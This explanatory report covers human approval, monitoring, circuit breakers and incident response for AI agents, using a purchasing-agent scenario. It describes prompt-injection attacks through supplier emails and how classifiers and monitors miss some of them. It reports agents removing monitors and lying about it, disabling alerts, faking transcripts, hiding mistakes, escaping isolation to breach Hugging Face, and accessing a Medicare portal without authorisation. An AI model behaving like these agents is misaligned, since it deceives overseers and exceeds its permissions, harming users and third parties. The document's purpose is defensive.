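The purchasing company has to decide which of the agent's actions must wait for a person's approval, who that person is and what they see on screen, so that people get a few clear requests about things they know.

### Setting up an approval

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend approval where a mistake would be expensive. For the purchasing agent, the procedure could look like this:

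1. The company, not the agent, writes down which actions need approval.
2. The company names an approver and a deputy for each of these actions. They have to know what a correct request looks like, have time to check it and be free to refuse.
3. When the agent proposes such an action, software holds it and sends a request to the approver.
4. If the approver agrees, the software carries out exactly that action. Any change to the amount, recipient or account cancels the approval.
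5. If the approver refuses or doesn't answer in time, the action doesn't happen.

The last step may leave an invoice unpaid and lead to a late fee. The company can reduce this risk by sending requests well before the due date and passing unanswered ones to the deputy. It shouldn't let a payment go through without approval, even if everyone is on holiday. The approval channel also needs protection so that only the approver can answer a request.

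*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a way to limit approval requests. Software first blocks everything on a list of forbidden actions, then allows everything on a list of low-risk ones, and sends only the rest to a person. The software would block the purchasing agent's attempt to change a supplier's bank account and allow it to read a catalogue. A first payment to a new supplier is on neither list, so it would go to finance. Because the software checks the forbidden list first, a tired approver can't approve an action the company has ruled out.

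### How much one person can check

Suppose the agent takes 500 actions a day. If someone in finance approves each one in 20 seconds, the work takes about 2.8 hours, and 20 seconds isn't long enough to open an order and compare it with an invoice. If only ten actions go to that person, they can spend three minutes on each and finish in half an hour.

Nobody reviews the other 490 requests in advance, so the benefit depends on which ten the rules select. In the studies of human review described earlier, people stopped about 14% of dangerous commands in long programming sessions and 60% of overreach in a short series of clear requests. If those rates applied here, reading all 500 requests would stop 14% of the harmful actions. Reading ten would stop more if those ten included at least a quarter of the harmful actions. Ten requests chosen at random would include 2% of them on average.

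### Five ways to arrange approval

A company doesn't have to choose between approving everything and approving nothing.

| Design | What the person sees | What it gains | New error it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each command | One action at a time | A chance to stop any single action | The person approves out of habit, or misses how several actions combine |
| Approval of a whole plan | The intended steps, before work starts | One decision, with the purpose in view | The agent departs from the plan, or the plan lacks a detail that matters |
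| Standing policy | A rule, once | No interruption in the cases it covers | An old or broad rule allows something nobody would approve today |
| Sandbox | Only requests to go outside it | Far fewer requests | Harm within the sandbox's limits goes unreviewed |
| Automatic review with escalation | Only what the reviewing software passes on | A check on many actions without waiting for a person | The software allows a dangerous action and the person never hears of it |

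Most products combine several of these methods. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval during a run, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 let users write rules. Wang and colleagues rate approval during a run as strong but tiring, though the measured catch rates suggest it is strong only while people still read the requests.

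Maria might approve a whole plan, such as collecting laptop offers, comparing them and ordering from the cheapest approved supplier. She can then object that the cheapest supplier delivered late last year, which she couldn't easily do if she saw only single commands. But the agent hasn't read any offers yet, so the plan can't name the supplier, the price or the account number. Any hidden instructions in an offer would also reach the agent after her approval. The company should therefore have software compare each later action with the plan, and ask Maria again once the supplier and the amount are known.

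**Standing policies.** A rule saves time only if it covers many cases, and people tend to make rules too broad. Anthropic found that by June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Many of these rules would let the agent run practically anything. Wang and colleagues point out that each click on "always allow" gives the agent more freedom, and that nothing in current products reduces it again. They blame permissions of this kind for the deletion of a production database by Replit's programming agent in July 2025. Giving each rule an expiry date would help. For example, a finance team could allow payments of up to €500 to one supplier until the end of June, and then decide whether to renew the rule.

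Software can also write the rules or predict what the user would decide, but both methods make mistakes. One rule-writing system that Wang and colleagues cite missed nearly 30% of the necessary restrictions. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share in various situations, then trained a system to predict their answers. Its predictions were 85.1% accurate, rising to 94.4% when it answered only where it was confident. However, participants often allowed too much or too little, and a system that predicted their choices perfectly would repeat those mistakes.

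**Sandboxes.** Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84% in the company's own use. At that rate, 500 requests would fall to 80, which would take about 27 minutes to review at 20 seconds each. The 84% figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions sandboxing prevents. Anthropic warns in Claude Code's documentation that a sandboxed agent can still alter any project files it has permission to change and, if it has network access, leak anything it can read.

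### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode, the automatic check that replaced most permission requests in Claude Code, is the best-documented example of the last design in the table. Anthropic describes how it handles an action:

1. Auto mode first sets aside any user rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. Narrower rules stay in force.
2. It allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, and actions that the user's remaining rules permit.
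3. It allows changes to files inside the project folder, because the user can review and undo them later.
4. Everything else goes to a classifier, a language model that judges whether to block the action. This includes shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.
5. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs.
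6. If it blocks the action, the same model considers the case again, this time reasoning step by step. Only a second "block" stops the action.
7. The agent then receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running without a user present, it stops.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it has read. The agent therefore can't argue for a bad action, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the classifier directly. A separate filter checks incoming content and warns the agent if something looks like an injection.

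In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent found matching branches on a shared server and tried to delete them. Auto mode would block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer and the deletion can't be undone.

Anthropic published error rates for the quick check and for both checks together:

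| | Safe actions blocked | Real overreach allowed | Artificial data theft allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Number of test cases | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |

The second check greatly reduces interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through. In 500 safe actions, the quick check alone would wrongly block about 42, and both checks together would block two. A company might reasonably accept the extra interruptions from using only the quick check for payments, but not for price comparisons. The 17% is imprecise because it comes from only 52 actions, and the true rate could be from about 8% to 30%.

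In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. This fits Wang and colleagues' argument that no model can work out permission from information the user never gave. They found no product in April 2026 that relied on a model to compare actions with the user's intentions. Auto mode does something close to this, and in October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps.

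The return to asking is a weaker safeguard than it may appear, because the count rises only when the classifier blocks something. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 500 safe actions would have about two blocks, so 20 blocks probably mean that something is wrong. But if the classifier allows a fraudulent payment at the first attempt, nobody gets a request to approve it. This is another reason for a fixed rule that sends first payments to new suppliers straight to finance.

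Anthropic has since made some rules stricter. The classifier should now never allow the agent to send code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The company also hired Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, to insert artificial attacks into real programming sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. In a set of attacks that Anthropic never received, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Anthropic's original announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, still recommends an isolated environment, which would limit the damage from the remaining misses.

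### Harmless steps with a forbidden result

Reviewing one action at a time has a weakness that neither a careful person nor a better classifier can fully remove. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give an example from accounting. A user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the totals:

1. The agent opens the invoices, as it must.
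2. It reads a supplier's note with hidden instructions, which lead it to copy the full invoice details into a file called report.csv.
3. It asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

Someone who sees only the third step has no reason to refuse it, because the user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent may send email, and the file name looks ordinary. The email is forbidden because of what the file contains, which depends on the second step. The purchasing agent's two orders of €4,500 are a similar case.

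To detect this, software has to trace where each file came from, much as taint tracing and CaMeL do. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that links each file to every source the agent used, without relying on the agent's description. Before the file leaves, the monitor compares those sources with the user's original restriction and classifies the transfer as allowed, forbidden or unknown. It uses "unknown" when part of the history is missing, because it doesn't treat missing history as evidence of safety.

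In tests with two small language models, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations. When it also blocked actions that it judged forbidden or unknown, harmful results fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks on one model, and from 58 to 7 on the other. Each model completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. Without its memory of earlier steps, the monitor detected only 20% of the violations that depended on those steps. It also needs complete records. When some were missing, it detected 64% of these violations, and the share of legitimate tasks completed dropped to 77%.

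### A study of requests that show consequences

Hossain and colleagues also tested what a person should see when a request reaches them. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four types of request. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests involving email, shared documents or purchasing. Six were legitimate and six broke a restriction the user had set.

The first type gave only a short description of the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps. The fourth arranged the same facts as the third around the action's consequence. In the invoice example, it showed just above the buttons that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.

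| Request showed | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging them by consequence seemed to help further, but the study was too small to confirm it. After statistical adjustment, volunteers' approval rate for forbidden actions was 7.9 percentage points lower with this arrangement than with the log (95% credible interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher). They also decided about five seconds faster.

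The new arrangement made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 with either version. One sentence may be too short to explain how a file passed through several others. Hossain and colleagues suggest showing the chain as a diagram or a series of steps.

Half of the requests in the study were bad, which would be very unusual in a company. Suppose finance receives 200 requests a month and one is fraudulent. At the study's rates, finance would have a 45% chance of stopping the fraud with the short description, and would refuse about 17 legitimate requests. With the consequence-based version, the chance would rise to 76%, but finance would refuse about 28 legitimate requests. Real rates would probably differ, since people who rarely see a bad request may become less suspicious. A fuller request also takes about twice as long to read as a short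 one, which is another reason to send only a few.

### Two requests for the same payment

The purchasing agent has ordered chairs from a new supplier, Halden Office, and wants to pay the invoice. A poor request might read:

> The agent is ready to complete the Halden Office order. All checks have passed. Approve?

Jonas, who works in finance, learns neither the amount nor where the money will go. "All checks have passed" may be the agent's own claim. A good request for the same payment gives him something to judge:

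> **Request:** Maria asked for twelve desk chairs for at most €4,000 in total.
>
> **Payment:** €3,600 to Halden Office, account ending 4471. This is the first payment to this supplier.
>
> **Effect:** The money would go to this account, not to the account ending 9028 that appears on the signed quote. The bank can rarely recover such a payment.
>
> **Evidence:** The warehouse received twelve chairs on 9 March. The new account number came from an email on 10 March. Nobody has confirmed it by phone.
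>
> **If you refuse or don't answer by 4 pm on 12 March:** No payment goes out. The invoice is due on 31 March.

Ordinary software, not the agent, fills in this whole form from the order, the quote, the warehouse records and the proposed bank transfer, with a link to each. As Hossain and colleagues propose, the form repeats the user's restriction, shows the exact action and the combined effect, and lets the reader check every claim. It also lists what nobody has checked.

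Suppliers do change banks, so the form doesn't label the different account number as fraud. Jonas can find out whether Halden Office changed banks by phoning the number on the signed quote. The software can detect that the account numbers differ, so the company could also have it block the payment until he records the call, leaving Jonas to spend his time on the check that software can't do.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

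For some AI systems, human oversight will be a legal duty in the European Union. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the main rule, which applies only to systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. Their providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to

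- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automatic output (automation bias);
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. Oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so it could be enough for a person to approve a few actions and supervise the rest. But for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

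Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its purpose. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. An agent that buys laptops and chairs is probably not high-risk, but the same software probably would be if the company's personnel department used it to rank applicants.

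The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments now in force, delayed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as ranking applicants, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, the European Commission gives a start date of 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned.

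A company that uses a high-risk system will also have a duty, under the European Commission's *Article 26*, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. IAPP warns that many companies point to an organisation chart and assume this is enough.

The AI Act can require awareness of automation bias, but awareness may not prevent it. An employee who has taken a course on it can still approve the 300th request of the day without reading it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, also examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility between a system's providers and its users for reducing this bias. In practice, the provider decides what a request can show, and the employer decides how many requests each person gets.

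### Who answers for a bad approval

Suppose Jonas receives the poor version of the request, approves it, and the €3,600 goes to a fraudster. He never saw that the account numbers differed, and if this was one of 500 requests that day, even a careful employee would probably have approved it. His manager may still conclude that he caused the loss, because the log contains his name and the time of his click. But disciplining him wouldn't prevent the next fraud, because his replacement would receive the same kind of request.

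The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to assign responsibility for errors clearly. In their example, several agents' decisions lead to a wrong payment, and incomplete logs make the cause hard to find. A person who approves payments at the end of such a chain may take the blame for everyone else but do little to protect the company from fraud.

A fairer test is whether a competent person with the same information and time could have recognised the problem and refused. If not, the people who designed the request and set the workload are mainly responsible. If Jonas had the good version and enough time but approved the payment without phoning, the company can reasonably hold him responsible for skipping that check.

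An employee could always claim to have been overloaded. To check such claims, the company should record what each approval request showed, how long the person had it open and how many other requests they handled that day. Planted test requests can also help. If most of the finance department approves the same fraudulent test payment, the company should redesign the approval request before blaming anyone.

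The approver also needs a third button, "I can't tell", which stops the action and sends the request to someone who knows more. With only "approve" and "refuse", a person who can't judge a payment has to guess, and is then held responsible for the loss if they wrongly approve it or the delay if they wrongly refuse it. If Jonas often presses the third button, finance should find out what information is missing from the requests he receives.

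## Monitoring, stopping and recovering

The purchasing agent takes most of its 500 daily actions without prior approval. When one of them does harm, the company has to notice, stop the agent and repair the damage, all of which require a record of what the agent did.

### What to record

Suppose hidden text in a supplier's email leads the agent to try to pay €4,800 to an unknown account. A useful record of that attempt would contain

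- the agent's identity, the versions of its model and rules, the employee it was working for and the credential it used;
- the inputs, including the supplier's email and any memory entries the agent had loaded;
- the tool call, with its amount, account number and time;
- the policy engine's decision to refuse the payment, and the reasons;
- the effect on the receiving system (here, the bank received nothing).

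Logs should include refused actions, which are easy to leave out because they had no effect. A refused payment may be the first sign of an attack, and the email that prompted it may also have led to other actions that the engine allowed.

The company should use the bank's records to determine the effect, because the agent's own account may be wrong. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* describes models that concealed mistakes and made up missing historical data while OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol.

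The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also recommend monitoring an agent's internal reasoning and flagging any difference between its stated intentions and its actions. When the purchasing agent splits one purchase into two orders of €4,500, the tool calls alone would look like two ordinary orders, but its reasoning might show that the split was meant to avoid a manager's check.

Recording everything produces very large logs with a lot of repetition. The company can save space by storing each email once and linking to it from every log entry that used it. The logs will also contain suppliers' prices and bank details, so only a few people should be able to read them. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the need for evidence with their privacy and deletion rules before an incident.

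### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

Agents have interfered with monitoring without any attacker asking them to. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* reports two cases that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. In one, GPT-6 Astra removed a monitoring component from a user's code because the example it was following didn't have one, then denied it when the user asked. In the other, a GPT-6.1 Sol agent turned off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team, citing an earlier instruction not to send the team any Slack messages.

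An attacker can also get an agent to delete records. In an example from the Five Eyes agencies, a malicious employee asks a maintenance agent to install a security update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because it has permission to.

The purchasing agent should therefore have no credential that can change its log. Separate software can write the entries to storage where they can be added but not changed. Each entry can include a hash of the one before it, so that an altered entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next. The Five Eyes agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

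Even well-protected storage can hold a record that was false when it was written. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. The agents had found a way to make their transcripts show a different command from the one they ran. About 7% of the evaluated transcripts contained such substitutions, all on a small scale. In the purchasing agent's case, the policy engine and the bank should each keep their own record on machines the agent can't reach.

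### Baselines and alerts

Some events should trigger an alert from the first day, such as a payment to an account outside the supplier register or an attempt to write to the log. The company can also plant a canary, a decoy that no legitimate task would touch, such as a fake payment key in a folder the agent has no reason to open. Any attempt to use the key means the agent or an intruder has gone where it shouldn't.

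Other alerts depend on knowing what is normal for a particular agent. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* summarises advice from Gee Rittenhouse of AWS, Eric Johnson of the security training organisation SANS Institute, and three AWS specialists. They recommend that companies start with their highest-risk agents and collect at least 30 days of data before tuning the detection rules. Baselines for human users don't suit agents. For instance, an older detection system will flag a programming agent as suspicious for running many processes at once.

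At 20 purchases per working day, the purchasing company would have about 420 purchases after 30 days. It could track ten measures for each one, such as emails read, tool calls and time taken. If it set each alert at a level that 1% of normal purchases exceed, it would get about two false alerts a day (20 × 10 × 0.01). A level that only one purchase in 1,000 exceeds would cut this to one a week, but 420 purchases are too few to determine that level.

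A month of data may also miss the end-of-quarter rush, and it may include an attack. If the agent's memory already contained a false entry, the resulting orders would become part of the baseline. Someone should review the most unusual purchases before the company accepts the month as normal.

As Help Net Security points out, the riskiest agents are running while the company collects this data. The finance director's maximum loss of €35,000 still holds, but a leaked contract could go unnoticed for the whole month. Collecting the data while the agent can only read and prepare drafts would be safer. However, the data wouldn't cover normal payments, so the company would need another month of data once the agent starts making them. Changing the model may also make the old baseline useless.

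### What a person can interrupt

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model got around its network restrictions during training and contacted a public chatbot. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

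An agent that makes one tool call every five seconds would make 216 calls in those first 18 minutes and 1,800 in two and a half hours. Whether a person can prevent a particular harm therefore depends on how many calls the agent needs to cause it.

| Harm | Time it takes | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| One payment to a false account, or one email with a contract attached | Under a second | A check before the call |
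| Fifty unwanted orders | About four minutes | An automatic stop after the first few |
| A long comparison of the wrong products | Half an hour | A person watching |
| A gradual shift towards more expensive suppliers | Weeks | A person reviewing the records |

The automatic stop in the second row, sometimes called a circuit breaker, suspends the agent without human confirmation when a measure crosses a threshold. The Five Eyes agencies also suggest automatically reducing an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. For example, the purchasing agent could lose its ability to order but still read offers, which makes a false alarm less disruptive.

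The September incident is a reason to test the stop mechanism itself. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes Control Room, which OpenAI introduced in November. Every research task has an identifier, and the software running the model must get permission from Control Room before the model produces output. Once a person or a monitoring model decides to stop a task, the output ends within 35 seconds. The software blocks all requests while Control Room is down. The 35 seconds don't include the time taken to notice a problem, which was 15 minutes in September.

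The purchasing company could copy the part about breakdowns. Its agent should require regular confirmation to continue, so that it halts if the stop system fails.

### When people step in

As users of programming agents gain experience, they move from approving actions towards supervising the agent. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of a study by Anthropic, reports that Claude Code's users let it work without manual approval more often over time. According to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a set of notes on the study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% to about 9%.

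CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* repeats Anthropic's explanation that experienced users stop reviewing each action and intervene when they need to. That is a reasonable way to work, but the figures don't show that these users interrupt the right actions. People also interrupt an agent because it is slow or they have changed their minds. Automatic approval may have risen partly because users had to approve every action until they changed the default settings. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users at the start.

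The median stretch of work between a user's messages lasted 45 seconds, so in half of all cases a person watching had less time than that to notice a problem. The longest stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A person watching has more time to interrupt those, but has to pay attention for much longer.

The agent also stopped to ask for clarification about twice as often as people interrupted it, according to AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode*. Asking helps with unclear requests, such as "order the same chairs as last time", but offers little protection against prompt injection, because a manipulated agent may not notice anything it should ask about.

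### The ten US practices

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, the NSA and CISA) issued voluntary advice under the title *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though the agencies say it may also apply to companies that use such agents. It groups ten practices into five stages.

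| Stage | Practices | Main advice |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Restrict access and networks. Test the controls before use. Run drills, and give outsiders a way to report incidents. |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity<br>4. Checking and protecting the monitors | Define each agent's boundaries. Monitor the model, its software, the machines and the network. Plant canaries. |
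| Respond | 5. Evidence<br>6. Shutdown | Keep model versions, logs and refused actions. Stop the affected runs, pause similar agents and revoke credentials. |
| Recover | 7. Checking containment before restarting | Rebuild from verified copies, fix the flaws and test every control. |
| Report | 8. Affected parties<br>9. Government<br>10. The public | Tell everyone whose systems the agent compromised. Meet legal duties, and share further details voluntarily. |

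The agencies tell organisations to assume, when building controls, that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". This is stricter than the usual assumption that an agent will stay within its limits unless someone attacks it.

They also define a near-miss as an event that didn't become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For the purchasing company, a payment that only the bank's limit stopped would be worth investigating as a near-miss, because every earlier layer had failed.

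Many monitors are language models, so they need protection. The agencies recommend assuming that an agent's output might contain an attack on the monitor that reads it. When investigators use models to analyse an incident, they should include some from a different family from the agent's and have people verify the key facts, because the agent and the models investigating it may share a weakness.

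Before restarting the agent, the organisation should show that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions. If the incident happened during training, a careless recovery could also reinforce the harmful behaviour or teach the model to hide it better.

### A response for the purchasing agent

The company should decide how it will respond to an incident before one happens. In *Incident response preparation AI systems* (2026), Robert Saul, who runs an incident response team at AWS, advises organisations to list their agents' identities and credentials, map where data flows, and write down how each system can fail. He also recommends a decision tree that covers what a company can isolate without halting its business and what the consequences of doing nothing would be. If the purchasing agent stops for a day, employees have to handle about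 20 purchases themselves, which is a small enough disruption for the company to stop the agent on suspicion alone.

Suppose that in March a dishonest but approved supplier sends an email that leads the agent to save a false note, according to which the company reorders €800 of printer toner every week. In May, an alert picks up four orders that no employee requested. The toner from two of them has arrived, and the agent has paid €1,600. The policy engine allowed the payments because the supplier, amounts and deliveries all matched. The response could go as follows:

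1. **Stop.** The circuit breaker suspends the agent and cancels any calls still waiting. The company also pauses other agents that share its memory.
2. **Revoke credentials.** Software cancels the agent's tokens and open sessions, including those with outside services. An engineer then tries an old token to make sure it no longer works.
3. **Block the network.** The agent's machine loses all outside connections, but logging continues.
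4. **Preserve evidence.** Engineers copy the agent's memory, the supplier's email, the logs and the current model and rule versions before anyone cleans up.
5. **Find the extent.** They search for every action since March that used the false note, and for messages the agent sent to other agents.
6. **Restore records.** Finance cancels the two open orders and asks for a refund on the others. Engineers remove the note from the agent's memory.
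7. **Notify.** The company tells the bank and any supplier or employee whose information leaked. It also checks whether the law requires a report.
8. **Fix and restart.** Engineers change the flaw that let the false note cause orders, test the change and ask the finance director to accept the remaining risk.

The first three steps should happen together, because a token can remain valid after the task is stopped. In the SANS and AWS advice, containment means revoking credentials, blocking outgoing connections, disabling tools and restricting data all at once. Step 4 should come before step 6, because deleting the note first would destroy the best evidence of what happened.

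The agent's credentials must not give access to the backups, or the agent could damage those as well. Last night's backup contains the false note, but one from before March lacks two months of correct entries. The company would do better to use the older backup for comparison and restore only the entries that came from the supplier's email. Rolling back software doesn't recover the money, so the refund depends on the supplier or the bank.

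Before restarting the agent, the company should fix the flaw that let the note into its memory, since removing the note only repairs the damage. It could require every order to refer to an employee's request, and block memory entries that come from emails until someone has checked them. It should then replay the March email in its test environment and confirm that no order follows. It should also test the logs, alerts, network limits and stop button, since the response may have changed them. The company can then restart the agent with less authority and restore the rest in stages if it works reliably.

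The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether planned fixes would address the underlying causes. METR says a full investigation can take weeks or months, and suggests a shorter one first to establish basic facts. The shorter investigation might give the purchasing company enough information to restart the agent with read-only access.

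### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI published this timeline of its agents' attack on Hugging Face in a technical report in August 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to an evaluation but advise that it doesn't need to stop. |
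| 5 July | After an outage, another alert leads responders to a compromised internal service. OpenAI takes it offline and revokes the agents' credentials. |
| 7 July | The evaluations resume. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives a new alert about its own systems. |
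| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two cases, tells Hugging Face and starts containment. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model that was mainly responsible. |

The isolation failed, but the monitoring produced a useful alert two weeks before the break-in. The people on call made the mistake of letting the evaluation continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs. More alerts alone wouldn't have solved this. A rule that any agent found outside its boundaries must stop would have taken the decision away from the person on call.

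The recovery in early July failed too. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted the evaluations two days after the shutdown, but agents got out through a different weakness the next day. The leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know how significant the message board was. Replaying the earlier incident would have tested only the old route. OpenAI also needed to find out why its agents kept looking for a way out.

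OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the evaluation to measure the models' full abilities. It believes the guardrails in its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe, which is plausible but hard to verify from outside. This difference in safeguards also means that the agents with the fewest safeguards depended most on a single barrier.

**Detection at Hugging Face.** Hugging Face noticed the break-in to its systems before OpenAI did. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its detection system uses language models to sort security signals, and a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. The company revoked credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and informed law enforcement. The attack had spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face afterwards changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

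Hugging Face then had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the evidence looked like an attack. It then used an open model on its own machines and analysed the events in hours instead of days. The purchasing company could prepare for the same problem by checking which model its investigators could use.

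OpenAI told Hugging Face about the connection on the day OpenAI found it, nine days after the break-in began. By then, Hugging Face had contained the intrusion but didn't know whose agents were responsible.

OpenAI has since rebuilt the affected systems and removed the compromised service from that research environment. It is also centralising its incident response. In its report, OpenAI concludes that prevention, detection and mitigation must not depend on one another.

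Wijk and colleagues confirmed much of the agents' behaviour from about 1,300 transcripts, but their review didn't cover OpenAI's response or planned fixes. The account of the missed alerts therefore relies on OpenAI's own report, though the company had little reason to invent evidence against itself. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* argues that known control methods would have prevented the incident, but warns that securing increasingly capable agents isn't a solved problem.

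### The Medicare portal

Access to an Australian government portal did less damage, but notification took much longer. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for information about public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to a portal with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It opened both public and non-public files. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, the Australian authorities said the agent had accessed no individuals' personal data.

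OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, 54 days after the access, during a review of its models' activity. It informed the Australian government 30 days later, on 10 September. Better monitoring could have shortened only the first delay. To shorten the second, a company needs someone with the authority to contact victims before the investigation is complete.

The limits on where the agent could go failed, and no live alert led OpenAI to stop it. The later review found the access because OpenAI still had records of what the agent had done. If OpenAI had deleted them after 30 days, it might never have found the access.

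OpenAI has since notified dozens of organisations about agents that got around their security controls or affected their systems in other unwanted ways, and its review will take several months. It has also set deadlines for publishing incidents, which are six business days for clear cases and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases can take longer, particularly if they involve third parties, so the deadlines may help least those organisations in Services Australia's position.

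### Whether the US practices help victims

Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, argues in TechRadar that the US practices leave victims dangerously exposed. This criticism is partly fair. CISA said the practices were particularly for unreleased systems with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Most of the advice concerns things only a developer has, such as model versions, training runs and reasoning records. A victim like Hugging Face first sees strange activity under a valid credential and doesn't know who is behind it. To investigate, it needs records of which accounts signed in, from where, and what they did.

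The practices cover victims to some extent. Developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even those that weren't its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their responders. They should also give outsiders a way to report a suspected incident. This might have helped in July, when Hugging Face had evidence of an attack but OpenAI had the agents responsible. But the practices are voluntary, so they couldn't have forced OpenAI to contact Services Australia sooner. A bill in the US Senate would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report incidents within 72 hours, but only those that pose an acute risk to national security.

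Excluding prompt injection is easier to defend. Organisations already have guidance for attacks, and leaving injected actions out of the definition of a control incident makes it easier to count cases where agents exceeded their task on their own. NIST also plans to update its general incident guidance to cover attacks on AI systems, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

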